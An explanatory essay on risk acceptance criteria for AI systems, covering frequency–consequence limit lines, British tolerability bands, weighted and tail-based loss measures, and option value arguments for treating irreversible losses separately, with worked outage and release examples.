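# Risk acceptance criteria for AI systems that weigh outage duration and irreversible loss

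## What a risk acceptance criterion is

A risk acceptance criterion is a rule stating which combinations of frequency and consequence are acceptable. Frequency is the expected number of events per unit of time, usually per year, and consequence is the harm one event does. Regulators and companies use these rules to decide whether an activity may continue as it is, needs more safeguards or must stop. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites a strict criterion from American aviation, under which a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

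Developers of the most capable AI systems mostly rely instead on capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that trigger safeguards and stand in for a direct limit on risk. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, object that capabilities are a source of risk and not the risk itself. A test score is an input to a risk calculation, but a decision-maker needs the output, which is the likelihood and amount of harm. A direct limit is hard to write for AI partly because data is missing and partly because of the kind of loss involved. Some losses last for years or can't be repaired, and one faulty model can take down every product that depends on it.

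### Risk, frequency and expected loss

Much of the vocabulary comes from engineers who worked on nuclear reactors. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduce a risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it happens. One set of answers makes a triplet (s, p, x) of scenario, likelihood and consequence, and the risk is the whole list:

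R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

The last line of the list covers scenarios that nobody has thought of. It gets a likelihood like the others, but the evidence for that likelihood is that no such event has happened so far, which is weak evidence when the technology is young.

Kaplan and Garrick distinguish frequency from probability. A frequency is the result of repeated trials, so a company that has logged 40 outages in four years can report ten a year. A probability expresses a degree of belief, which is all an analyst has for events that have never happened. The two combine in statements such as "we are 90% confident that this happens less than once in 1,000 years". A criterion for rare events therefore has to specify a level of confidence as well as a frequency, or two honest analysts can reach opposite conclusions about the same system.

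From the list one can compute an exceedance frequency, the expected yearly number of events at least as large, or at least as long, as a stated value. If f is the yearly frequency of each scenario, then

F(x) = the sum of f over all scenarios whose loss is x or more.

Plotting this against x gives a falling curve. Many criteria set an upper bound on that curve, called a frequency–consequence limit, which allows lower frequencies for worse consequences. When the consequence is the number of deaths, N, the limit is an F–N line.

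Expected loss compresses the list further, into a single number: the sum, over all events, of frequency times size of loss. Kaplan and Garrick think it misleading to define risk this way, because the product equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance, which are "clearly not the same thing at all". They prefer to define risk as probability *and* consequence, and to keep the curve. Expected loss is useful for some purposes, such as setting a maintenance budget, but it fails as the only test of acceptability, as a small example below shows.

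### The three bands

British regulators sort risks into three bands. The scheme goes back to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations, according to *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, wrote for sites with major accident hazards. The fullest account is HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). HSE (2025) has since archived that document and is turning the framework into web pages, but does not intend to change its principles.

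The unacceptable band is at the top. An activity there has to change or end whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it. The broadly acceptable band is at the bottom, where risks are about as small as those people ignore in daily life. The tolerable band is between them. People put up with a risk there for a benefit, provided that the operator has reduced the risk as far as reasonably practicable. Most arguments between regulators and operators are about risks in this band. HSE puts the upper boundary for one person's annual risk of death at 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public, and the lower boundary at 1 in a million for both. It calls these figures guidelines and admits that the upper ones "rarely bite". For example, the death rate in construction was 1 in 21,438 in 1999/2000.

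"Reasonably practicable" has a legal meaning there. The operator must take a safety measure unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has no formula for "grossly", but its *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) gives a factor of ten as the starting point for high risks. At that factor, an operator would have to spend £8 million on a measure that would avoid £1 million of harm. The duty applies in all three bands, including the lowest. ONR also insists that "tolerable" does not mean "acceptable", because a tolerable risk must still be kept under review and reduced further when possible.

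Kaplan and Garrick would dispute the top band because they think no risk is acceptable or unacceptable by itself. In their view, a decision-maker compares the costs, benefits and risks of each option, and the acceptable risk is the one that comes with the best option. The middle band works in much the same way. HSE adds a ceiling since weighing costs and benefits alone places no upper limit on risk, and it believes society rejects some risks because their consequences are too extreme, however unlikely. A special rule for irreparable harm from AI relies on some version of HSE's argument.

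ONR does not apply the bands to security, because an intelligent adversary plans and adapts, and the likelihood of an attack is harder to estimate numerically than that of many safety risks. For AI systems, the bands therefore fit outages and accidents better than deliberate misuse.

### Size, duration, reversibility and reach

HSE's figures all concern death, but AI failures cause more varied losses, so it helps to separate four features of a loss. Size is the amount lost, in deaths, money or hours of service. Duration is the time until what was lost is restored, which for a service is the outage duration. Reversibility is whether anyone can restore what was lost. Reach is the number of people or systems that one event affects.

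These features can vary independently. A fault in a model that thousands of shops use for payments may have enormous reach but last only a few hours. A clinic that loses its only copy of its patients' notes suffers a permanent loss that hardly anyone else notices. Reach grows through common-cause failure, in which one shared cause makes several systems fail. Reach also changes how people judge a risk, even when the risk to each person is small. HSE gives the example of a railway disaster, where the average passenger runs little risk but the public may find the total risk unacceptable.

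To keep several features in view at once, Kaplan and Garrick treat damage as having several dimensions, which turns the risk curve into a surface. Their example is a table, for a train carrying spent nuclear fuel, of the probability that at least N people receive at least a dose D. A table for an AI system could give the yearly frequency with which at least N services are down for at least D hours. Reducing such a table to one number requires weights, and HSE concedes that some of them have no generally agreed values. One of its examples is the weight given to the fear of irreversibly affecting future generations.

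Writers on environmental change use the word "irreversible" constantly, but often without defining it. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, a systematic literature review, found no explicit definition in 74.7% of the articles that used such terms in a substantive way. The *Annex I Glossary* of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, defines a disturbed state as irreversible on a given time scale if recovery "due to natural processes" takes substantially longer than the time scale of interest. Under this definition, whether a state is irreversible depends on both the time scale and the means of recovery considered.

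Whether a loss is irreversible depends equally on the time horizon and the means of recovery. The World's *The climate word of the day is 'irreversible'* (2014) explains that an earlier IPCC report compared the recovery time with the time the system had taken to reach the disturbed state. By that comparison, if a data centre fails in one second and needs 100 hours of repairs, the outage is irreversible, because recovery is so much slower than the failure. Against a horizon of ten years, the same outage is a brief interruption. The IPCC's wording also refers to recovery by natural processes, which never restart a crashed server, so it would make every outage permanent, although an engineer with a backup may need only an afternoon to restore service. For AI systems, it is more useful to define an irreversible loss as one that no available means can restore within the stated horizon. The means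 must be available when the loss happens, so a technique that someone may invent later does not count.

Compensation is a separate matter. Suppose that a fault erases an archive worth $10 million to its owners, that backups bring back $6 million worth of it, and that an insurer pays $3 million. The residual loss, what remains lost after recovery and compensation, is $1 million. But $4 million worth of the archive is still gone for good. (Residual *risk*, a common term in risk management, is different again: it is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, before anything has gone wrong.)

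### Three failures with the same expected loss

A hypothetical AI service can fail in three ways. Failure A is a one-hour outage that happens ten times a year. Failure B is a 100-hour outage that happens once in ten years. Failure C is the permanent loss of the service, with a yearly frequency of 1.14 in 10,000, or about once in 8,800 years. A failure's size is the number of hours of service lost. All three failures affect the same users, so their consequences differ only in duration and reversibility.

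A permanent loss has no end, so the analyst has to choose when to stop counting. With a horizon of ten years from the loss, each occurrence of C counts as 87,600 hours.

| Failure | Yearly frequency | Hours lost per event | Expected hours lost a year, ten-year horizon | Expected hours lost a year, 50-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 10 × 1 = 10 | 10 |
| B | 0.1 | 100 | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 10 |
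| C | 0.000114 | 87,600 or 438,000 | 0.000114 × 87,600 ≈ 10 | 0.000114 × 438,000 ≈ 50 |

The three are equal on the ten-year count. They would be interchangeable under a contract that promised an average availability of 99.89% (10 hours lost out of 8,760), though few customers would see them that way. C becomes five times as bad as the others with a 50-year horizon, but with a one-year horizon its expected loss is one hour, the smallest of the three, even though the service is the same. The result also depends on where the count starts. If the analyst includes only hours that fall within the next ten years, C drops to about 5 hours a year, because on average the loss would come halfway through.

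Exceedance frequencies distinguish between the failures. The service has about 10.1 outages a year of at least one hour, about 0.1 a year of at least 100 hours, and 0.000114 a year that last longer than 100 hours. The last figure is the same over a ten-year or a 50-year horizon, and a limit on it would constrain only C.

An operator might never be able to show that it meets such a limit. ONR notes that rare, severe risks usually come with little historical experience and more uncertainty. If C's true frequency of permanent loss is 1.14 in 10,000 a year, the chance of five years without one is 99.9%. If the true frequency is a hundred times higher, the chance is still 94%. Five years without a loss is therefore very weak evidence for the lower frequency over the higher one.

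### Per what, and over what period

*Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 2025) describes risk in its simplest form as the probability that a system fails in a given time frame. A criterion has to specify both the system and the time frame, and carelessness about either can change its meaning by orders of magnitude. For instance, Ziosi and colleagues give the British boundaries for the risk of death per plant-year, whereas HSE states them per person per year. A plant with 1,000 neighbours, where each neighbour's annual risk of death is at the limit of 1 in 10,000, just meets the per-person criterion. Yet the expected number of deaths among the neighbours is 0.1 a year, a thousand times what a limit of 1 in 10,000 for the whole plant would allow.

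HSE sets a limit of once in 5,000 years for an accident that kills 50 people or more at a "single major industrial activity". A footnote defines the activity to include, for example, all the chemical units that one company controls at one location, or a cross-country pipeline. Without this definition, an operator could divide its site into ten parts and claim the full allowance for each.

An AI developer could do the same with models. Suppose that failure C's frequency of 1.14 in 10,000 a year applies to each model. The expected number of permanent losses is then 0.0023 a year for a company that runs 20 models, and 0.023 a year, or one in about 44 years, for an industry with 200. These figures are the same whether or not the models fail independently. If the failures share a cause, however, the losses come in fewer, larger events, and a limit per model does not account for this.

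Organisations can also manipulate the period over which risk is measured. HSE worried that an employer might keep each worker's exposure short by dismissing people and hiring replacements, so it assesses the risk to a hypothetical person with a fixed pattern of exposure, such as a forty-hour week. Similarly, if an AI developer replaces its model every six months, a limit of 1 in 1,000 over the life of each model would let it run a risk of about 2 in 1,000 every year.

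Some developers assess a new model's risk only against a baseline, such as their own previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can climb unnoticed when the baseline moves. If each release is 10% riskier than the last, ten releases multiply the risk by 2.6, even though each increase looks small. An absolute yearly limit on the risk from everything a company runs would expose the rise. Where several companies depend on the same component, the limit would have to cover the industry.

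## Ways of giving large and long losses extra weight

Failures A, B and C each have an expected loss of ten hours a year. Anyone who thinks C is worse needs a criterion that can give a loss weight more than proportional to its size. *An overview of quantitative risk measures for loss of life* summarises about 25 measures, each a mathematical function of an event's probability and consequences. A regulator can deal with long and permanent losses in four ways: set a sloping limit on frequencies, weight each loss before adding the losses up, average only the worst cases, or forbid trade-offs for some losses.

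### The slope of a limit line

The simplest sloping limit is

F(x) ≤ k / x^a

where F(x) is the exceedance frequency of losses of size x. The constant k is the highest yearly frequency that the rule permits for losses of one unit or more, and the exponent a sets how quickly the permitted frequency falls as losses grow. On a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, the limit is a straight line with a slope of −a.

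If a = 1, a loss ten times as large has to be ten times as rare. *Safety Standards*, a TU Delft textbook chapter, calls this line risk neutral because it weights frequency and size equally. If a = 2, a loss ten times as large has to be a hundred times as rare, so the line is risk averse.

The idea of giving large losses extra weight goes back to F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear expert. Reactor designers in the 1960s had to show that a plant could withstand a short list of reference accidents, and Farmer thought the list was arbitrary. Wellock (2021) recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that Farmer proposed in 1967 to consider a whole range of accidents and to set a maximum release of iodine-131, a radioactive isotope, for each level of probability. He believed that the public minded one large accident more than many small ones, so he bent the curve of these limits to require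 large releases to be even rarer.

How far Farmer bent the line is less certain. According to a reader's comment under NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a history post by the American nuclear regulator, the original exponent was 3/2. The commenter says he was a junior engineer in British reactor design, found the criterion impossible to use in that form, and persuaded Farmer through intermediaries to change the exponent to 1. This is one man's memory four decades later. If he is right, the extra weight on large releases disappeared from the line within about two years.

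Farmer's line also differed from later ones in that it applied to single accident sequences. Okrent (1975), in *On Limit-Line Curves in Risk Evaluation*, pointed out that a plant with many sequences just below the line could therefore have a much higher total risk than the line suggested. Suppose an AI service has ten separate faults, each causing a 100-hour outage once in ten years. Under a limit of 20/x, a 100-hour outage may happen 0.2 times a year, so each fault passes at 0.1. Together, however, the faults cause about one such outage a year, five times the limit. Using an exceedance frequency avoids this problem because it counts all the faults together.

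Munera and Yadigaroglu (1986) instead interpret Farmer's line as a probability density, which gives the frequency of losses near a given size x rather than of all losses above it. A density that falls as 1/x² corresponds to an exceedance curve that falls as 1/x, so two analysts can quote different exponents for the same rule. F–N lines avoid this confusion by showing the frequency of events that cause N or more deaths.

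### The three failures against two lines

The following comparison assumes that A, B and C all apply to one service, with x in hours and a ten-year horizon for C.

| Loss of at least | Yearly frequency, A, B and C together | Limit 20/x | Limit 20/x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10.1 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 hours | 0.1001 | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| 87,600 hours | 0.000114 | 0.000228 | 0.0000000026 |

The service passes 20/x at about half the limit in each row. Under 20/x², A still passes, but B is 50 times too frequent and C is about 44,000 times too frequent. To comply, the operator would have to show that it permanently loses the service no more than once in 384 million years.

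No operator could show that. According to Wellock, American nuclear regulators had the same problem around 1970, when they adopted an informal goal of one in ten million for any single accident scenario. Confirming that figure would have taken generations of operating experience. Such targets also tempt people to invent figures. General Electric put the odds that a reactor would fail to shut down after a routine disturbance at less than one in 400 trillion, while experts in three countries estimated between one in 100 and one in 10,000. A steep line for AI would create the same temptation at its far end, where there is the least evidence.

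The verdicts depend on two further choices. One is the size of loss at which the extra weight begins. The lines 20/x and 20/x² meet at one hour, so every longer outage faces a stricter limit under 20/x². If the regulator measures x in days and keeps the number 20, the 20/x² limit is 20 a year at one day. The limit for a 100-hour outage, which lasts 4.2 days, rises to 1.15 a year. B then passes easily, but C is still 76 times too frequent.

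The other choice is the horizon, the number of years for which a permanent loss is counted. With 50 years instead of ten, C counts as 438,000 hours and exceeds even the neutral line by a factor of 2.5. Without a horizon, a permanent loss is infinitely long and the permitted frequency is zero, whatever the exponent. Regulators can avoid this by ending the line at some point. TU Delft lists cut-offs in frequency and in consequence among the features that define an F–N criterion. The engineer who commented on the NRC post recalls a frequency below which his team did no further work, which "can save a lot of money". A cut-off at one in a million a year would relax the demand on C from once in 384 million years to once in a million years.

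### Weighting each loss before adding

A second method keeps the sum from the expected loss but raises each loss to a power first:

score = the sum over all events of f × x^b

With b = 1, this is the expected loss. With b = 1.5, a 100-hour outage counts as much as 1,000 one-hour outages, because 100 to the power 1.5 is 1,000. A then scores 10 × 1 = 10, B scores 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, and C scores 0.000114 × 87,600^1.5, or about 2,960. C makes up 96% of the total of about 3,070, so an operator who wanted to lower the total would work almost entirely on C. The exponent also magnifies the effect of the horizon. Extending it from ten years to 50 multiplies C's expected loss by five and its weighted score by eleven, to about 33,000.

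When outages differ in both duration and the number of firms affected, the analyst has to decide which of the two deserves extra weight. Suppose one event cuts off 1,000 firms for an hour and another cuts off ten firms for 100 hours. Both total 1,000 firm-hours. If only the duration is raised to the power 1.5, the first event scores 1,000 and the second 10,000. If only the number of firms is raised to that power, the first scores about 31,600 and the second about 3,160. If total firm-hours are raised to that power, the scores are equal. Unless a rule against "large" AI failures specifies the dimension, analysts applying it could therefore rank either event as worse.

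The Swiss risk consultant Høj notes in the slides *F-N Criterion lines* that a limit line's exponent is equivalent to the exponent in a weighted loss. Capping the weighted sum is stricter than applying the line. Losses of size x or more contribute at least F(x) × x^a to the sum of f × x^a, so if an operator keeps that sum below k, F(x) can't exceed k/x^a at any size. Meeting the line doesn't guarantee that the sum stays below k. For example, A, B and C together pass the line 20/x, but their expected loss is 30 hours a year, which would break a cap of 20.

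Dutch flood engineers add weight through the standard deviation, a measure of how widely yearly losses vary around their average. As TU Delft explains, the rule for the whole country is

E(N) + kσ(N) ≤ 100β

where E(N) is the expected number of deaths a year, σ(N) is the standard deviation, k is an index of risk aversion (with a proposed value of 3, and unrelated to the k in the limit line), and β is a factor that is larger for voluntary activities. Rare disasters raise the standard deviation far more than the average. If the rule is applied to hours and outages strike independently at random, the left-hand side comes to about 19 for A, 105 for B and 2,820 for C. These figures are close to the scores with the power 1.5, because for failures with equal expected loss the standard deviation grows with the square root of the size.

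An exponent of 2 can also follow from this rule because the rule uses a standard deviation. Take M independent sites, each with a yearly probability p of an accident that kills N people. For small p, the standard deviation of the national total is about N√(Mp). If the average total is small enough to ignore, the rule becomes p ≤ (100β / (k√M))² / N², a line with a = 2. With β = 0.03, k = 3 and 1,000 sites, the constant is 0.001, which matches the line the Netherlands uses for industrial sites. In this derivation, the strength of the aversion enters only through k.

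### Expected shortfall

Expected shortfall, a measure from finance, is the average loss in the worst cases. The analyst takes the worst years, up to a chosen share of all possible years, and averages their losses. This leaves out ordinary years, so their small losses don't lower the average.

The next table gives the expected shortfall, in hours, when each failure occurs alone. The calculation treats outages as independent random events and counts the whole ten-year loss from C in the year it happens.

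| Share of years in the average | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 16 | 100 | 100 |
| Worst 1% | 19 | 148 | 1,000 |
| Worst 0.01% | 25 | 304 | 87,600 |

B and C tie when averaged over the worst 10% of years. Over the worst 1%, C is almost seven times as bad as B, and over the worst 0.01% it is nearly 300 times as bad. The gap grows because C happens in about one year in 8,800. Even among the worst 1% of years, 99 in 100 contain no permanent loss, and their zeros pull the average down. The average equals the full loss only when the share of years is no larger than C's frequency.

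Expected shortfall needs no exponent, which makes it easier to explain to a board or a parliament. But the choice of the share, like the choice of an exponent, determines how much extra weight large losses get. An operator who reported the worst 10% of years would make a permanent loss look no worse than a four-day outage. Expected shortfall also ignores everything outside the chosen share, so a company could let one-hour outages become more frequent for some time before the figure for the whole service changed much.

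### Limits that allow no trade-off

Lexical limits are named after dictionary order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. In the strict version, the decision-maker first compares options by their risk of permanent loss and considers outages only to break ties.

Strict priority is hard to defend because ties almost never happen. Suppose an operator can either eliminate A and B completely or reduce C's frequency from 1.14 to 1.13 in 10,000 a year. The first option saves an expected 20 hours a year and the second about five minutes. Strict priority requires the second, and would keep requiring such reductions as long as any were possible.

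A more practical version sets a ceiling on the risk of the protected loss and permits trade-offs only among options below it. With a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year, the operator has to reduce C slightly, however reliable the service otherwise becomes. Once C is below the ceiling, the operator can spend its money on A and B. The difficulty now is that a small reduction from 1.01 to 0.99 in 10,000 decides whether the service may run, while a much larger one from 0.99 to 0.5 does not count under the ceiling. British regulators lessen this problem by requiring operators to keep reducing tolerable risks where reasonably practicable.

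The Dutch approach to flood defence has a similar structure. TU Delft describes how engineers derive one acceptable failure probability from the risk to an individual, another from the risk of many deaths, and a third from costs and benefits. They can then apply the strictest of the three, so that a good result on one test can't make up for a bad result on another. Whether irreversible losses deserve their own test depends on arguments about keeping options open, which can't be derived from a formula for the size of a loss.

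### Evans and Verlander's objection

Limit lines have a logical flaw that weighted sums avoid. In *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, Evans and Verlander (1997) argued that the lines can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent decisions. They proposed minimising expected disutility (the average harm from accidents) instead.

Evans and Høj (2023) restate the argument step by step in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*. To judge a system against a line, one divides its exceedance frequency by the limit at every size and takes the largest ratio, v. The system passes if v is 1 or less. The result therefore depends only on the size at which the system comes closest to the line, or exceeds it most.

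The limit can therefore lead to unreasonable verdicts, rejecting a service with a much lower expected loss than one it accepts. A service whose only failure is a 100-hour outage 0.21 times a year breaks the limit of 20/x, although its expected loss is only 21 hours a year. Another service has outages of every length from one hour to ten years and passes because it exactly meets the limit at every point, but its expected loss is about 248 hours a year. In Høj's example, which concerns deaths, two systems that just meet the same limit differ in total risk by a factor of 7.5.

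The inconsistency appears when systems are combined. Evans and Verlander require that two intolerable systems should also be intolerable in combination, when the limit for the combination is the sum of their separate limits. Suppose two AI services each have a limit of 20/x. Service 1 has a ten-hour outage three times a year, and Service 2 has a 100-hour outage 0.3 times a year.

| System | Size of loss | Yearly frequency | Limit | Verdict |
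|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 10 hours or more | 3 | 2 | Fails |
| Service 2 | 100 hours or more | 0.3 | 0.2 | Fails |
| Both, limit 40/x | 10 hours or more | 3.3 | 4 | Passes |
| Both, limit 40/x | 100 hours or more | 0.3 | 0.4 | Passes |

Both services fail alone but pass once one company owns them, although no outage has become rarer or shorter. Each service exceeds its allowance for outages of a different size, and after the merger the other service's unused allowance at that size covers the excess. Under a cap on expected loss, they fail both before and after the merger, because each service loses 30 hours a year against a cap of 20, and together they lose 60 against a cap of 40.

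Evans and Høj give an example involving deaths in which two systems exactly meet their limits, but together reach only 55% of the combined limit. Two systems that pass their limit lines separately also pass together if their failures are separate events. With a = 2, this no longer holds when failures share a cause. Suppose two services each lose 100 hours 0.002 times a year, which just meets 20/x². If one fault brings both down, the loss is 200 service-hours, still 0.002 times a year, which is twice the combined limit of 0.001 at that size. Failing the combination seems reasonable here, because the shared fault has turned two moderate losses into a larger one.

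Defenders of lines can reply that a regulator can fix in advance what counts as one system, as HSE does for industrial sites, so that nobody gains by merging systems. This is easier for a chemical works than for an AI company, which can easily combine two products on paper. A regulator can also treat the line as a prompt for closer examination. TU Delft reports that Dutch authorities have to justify their decision whether or not a site exceeds the line. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) similarly recommends that AI developers use risk thresholds to inform decisions, but not as the sole basis of a strict rule.

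Lines also separate what the operator knows from what it guesses. C accounts for 96% of the weighted sum, and C's frequency is the least certain number in the calculation. If that estimate is a hundred times too high, the true total is about 140 instead of 3,070. The same error barely changes whether one-hour and 100-hour outages meet a line, because C hardly affects those frequencies.

These replies do not refute the logical point. They support using a line to detect dangerous parts of the curve, but a company that compares whole systems or adds up a portfolio of models also needs a sum.

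### Lives lost in small accidents

Giving large accidents extra weight can also lead to more deaths, and this objection applies to weighted sums as much as to lines. Suppose a safety budget can prevent either ten accidents a year that each kill one person, or an accident that kills 100 people and is expected once in 50 years. The first option saves ten lives a year in expectation and the second saves two. But with an exponent of 2, the small accidents score 10 and the large one scores 0.02 × 100² = 200. A regulator who follows the score chooses the second option, and eight more people die in an average year.

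Linnerooth-Bayer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, describes and then questions the view that officials should be risk neutral because they have a moral duty to save as many lives as they can. Supporters of this view object that giving large accidents extra weight would mean valuing a life more when it is lost alongside others. She replies that saving the most lives matches what people want only if they care about nothing except their odds of survival.

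Her example has three risks to 1,000 people, each with one expected death. In the first, everyone independently faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. In the second, there is a 1 in 10 chance that everyone faces a 1 in 100 chance of death. In the third, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all 1,000 die together. Each person's chance of death is the same in all three, so people who care only about survival would pay the same amount to remove any of them.

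Linnerooth-Bayer distinguishes two possible reasons why a person may still prefer the first risk. One is an aversion to many deaths at once, which she thinks is more open to the moral objection. The other is an aversion to a shared fate, in which one chance event decides the outcome for everyone and nobody has much control over it. The distinction matters for AI because a fault in a widely used model is such an event for all its users. An exponent on the number of deaths captures only the first aversion. To address the second, a criterion would have to count how many people are exposed to the same cause.

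*Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* rejects exponents for a different reason. It draws on several empirical studies to argue that no function of the number of deaths can represent an accident's effect on society, partly because accidents are signals of future trouble. A small accident that reveals an unknown flaw can then matter more than a large one whose cause everyone understands. If so, the trade-off between ten deaths and two leaves out what people learn from each accident.

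### What an exponent implies

An exponent is easier to judge when converted into an exchange rate, so the table shows how many one-hour outages count as much as one longer loss.

| Exponent | One 100-hour outage | One permanent loss, ten-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 87,600 |
| 1.5 | 1,000 | 26 million |
| 2 | 10,000 | 7.7 billion |

At ten a year, 7.7 billion one-hour outages would take 770 million years. An operator who chose an exponent of 2 because it seemed cautious might reconsider after seeing this figure.

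Høj does the same conversion with money, starting from 7 million Swiss francs for one death. With an exponent of 2, an accident that kills 100 people carries an extra cost of 69 billion francs beyond the deaths themselves, and one that kills 1,000 carries nearly 7 trillion. With an exponent of 3, the extra cost for 1,000 deaths is 7,000 trillion francs, while the yearly output of all countries is less than 100 trillion. If the extra weight stands for indirect consequences, such as disruption and lost trust, he recommends modelling those directly. *Evaluating Alternatives Involving Potential Fatalities* offers one way to do so, with separate preference models for the direct personal impact of deaths and their indirect impact on society.

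We can also calculate the exponent from an operator's preferences. An operator that would accept 500 one-hour outages to avoid one of 100 hours has an implied exponent of about 1.35. With that exponent, it should accept nearly five million one-hour outages to avoid one permanent loss. If the operator finds that number too low or too high, its preferences don't follow a single power of duration. This would be true of many operators. For example, a clinic that can work from printed records for two days may hardly notice a 40-hour outage but have to turn patients away after 50 hours.

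No calculation can determine which exchange rate is right. Koessler and colleagues note that choosing a type of criterion may reflect an ethical view that people rarely state, and they consider regulators the most legitimate actors to set risk thresholds. Surveys can at least show which exchange rates the public would accept, and whether people want the extra weight at all.

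## Why irreversible losses may need a limit of their own

An exponent treats a permanent loss as a very long outage. Economists treat it separately because it takes away a choice that people might want to make differently once they know more. This reason does not depend on the length of the loss or on a dislike of large accidents. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in an article on investment decisions the same year, developed this idea into what economists now call option value.

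### The value of choosing later

In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) restates the theory using the standard example of a tract of land. A planner can preserve or develop the land in each of two periods, and development is permanent. The planner doesn't yet know which use will bring the greater benefit in the second period, but will know when that period starts. Preserving the land now keeps both uses possible, whereas developing it now means the planner can't act on that knowledge when it comes.

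The option value is what the planner gains by making the second choice with the information instead of without it:

option value = E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

D and P are the second-period benefits of development and preservation, and E is the average over all possible outcomes. The first term describes a planner who learns and then picks the better use, while the second describes one who picks the use that looks better on average. The first term is never smaller than the second, because a planner can always ignore what they learn. The argument doesn't need risk aversion, since it holds for a planner who cares only about averages.

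The same reasoning applies to the release of an AI system. Suppose a developer believes there is a 0.9 probability that its system is safe. The developer can release the system now, or wait until tests show whether the system is safe and release it only if it is.

| Decision | Payoff if safe | Payoff if harmful | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, when the developer can undo a release | 10 | −10 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 |
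| Release now, when it cannot | 10 | −50 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 |
| Wait and learn | 8 | 0 | 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 |

The developer should go ahead with the release if it can be undone, because 8 is more than 7.2, and should wait if it can't. The probability of harm is the same in both cases, so waiting is better in the second case only because the release can't be undone.

This follows from the option value formula. Suppose the developer waited but learned nothing, and a harmful system would still cause a loss of 50. A later release would be worth 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 50 = 2.2 on average. With the information, waiting is worth 7.2, so the option value is 5. Delay reduces the expected benefit by 1.8, since the developer gives up 2 units of benefit in the 90% of cases where the system is safe. Waiting is therefore better than releasing immediately by 3.2. When the developer can undo the release, the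 option value is only 1, which is less than the 1.8 lost to delay.

Irreversibility also raises the confidence the developer needs before an immediate release. The developer should release at once if the probability of safety is above 83% with a loss of 10, or above 96% with a loss of 50. The acceptable chance of harm therefore falls from 1 in 6 to 1 in 26.

Fisher stresses that postponing a decision gains nothing if no information arrives in the meantime. If the tests never reject a safe system but detect only some of the harmful ones, they must detect at least 36% of the harmful systems for waiting to be better than immediate release. A developer that pauses for six months without running informative tests incurs the losses from delay without gaining any option value.

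### Sunstein's two meanings of "irreversible"

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein applies option value to regulation in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). He argues that when regulators know little about the likelihood or size of an irreversible harm, they should be willing to pay for the option of preventing it later. He calls this the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Keeping that option open might mean a delay, a cheaper partial measure or research. The amount worth paying depends on what is at stake, so the principle doesn't justify every precaution.

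In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), Sunstein distinguishes this idea from a second meaning of the word. People also call a loss irreversible when nothing can replace what was lost, as when a species goes extinct. Money may compensate them without replacing the thing itself, as with the insurance payment for the erased archive.

The two meanings support different rules. Option value doesn't strictly require a separate limit. In the release decision, comparing expected payoffs gave the right answer once the developer included waiting among its choices. A separate limit would be a practical shortcut for developers and regulators who can't estimate the payoffs or who tend to forget the option to wait. The second meaning gives a stronger reason for a separate limit. If no number of saved hours can replace what a permanent loss destroys, adding the two together is the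 wrong test, and a ceiling on permanent loss that allows no trade-off makes more sense.

Sunstein himself raises the objection that almost every act is irreversible in some sense, because time runs in one direction. An operator can restore a service after a one-hour outage but cannot recover the lost hour. A rule against all irreversible effects would therefore forbid almost every act, including enforcing the rule. Defining irreversibility by a stated time horizon and the available means of recovery would narrow the rule, and setting a minimum size of loss would narrow it further. OpenAI's test of whether a harm is "irremediable" also depends on what counts as a remedy.

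### Precaution and delay can be irreversible too

The OECD points out that the costs of an investment or policy, as well as the harm, may be irreversible. It gives the example of a fishing fleet, which owners can't easily convert to another use. Fisher proves that the option value of preserving land has the same form as the value of postponing an investment in a factory whose cost the owner can't recover. A precaution whose cost can't be recovered is also an investment of this kind, so option value can be a reason to postpone it.

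Suppose a developer could spend 3 on a recovery system that would reduce the loss caused by a harmful release from 50 to 10. If the chance of harm is 0.1, the system saves 4 on average, for a net gain of 1. But suppose the harm develops slowly, and a system built after the first signs of trouble would still save 20. The developer could then wait and spend the money only in the one case in ten where the system is needed, for an expected gain of 0.1 × (20 − 3) = 1.7. Waiting is better here, even though the late system saves only half as much. If the harm were sudden, a late system would save nothing, and the developer should build the system now.

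*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) applies similar reasoning to AI policy. It recommends that governments avoid overregulation in the short term while they build the capacity to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. This proposal keeps regulatory choices open, whereas delaying a release keeps open the choice not to release. Option value can support both, and they conflict only if an irreversible harm could arrive before the government is ready to act.

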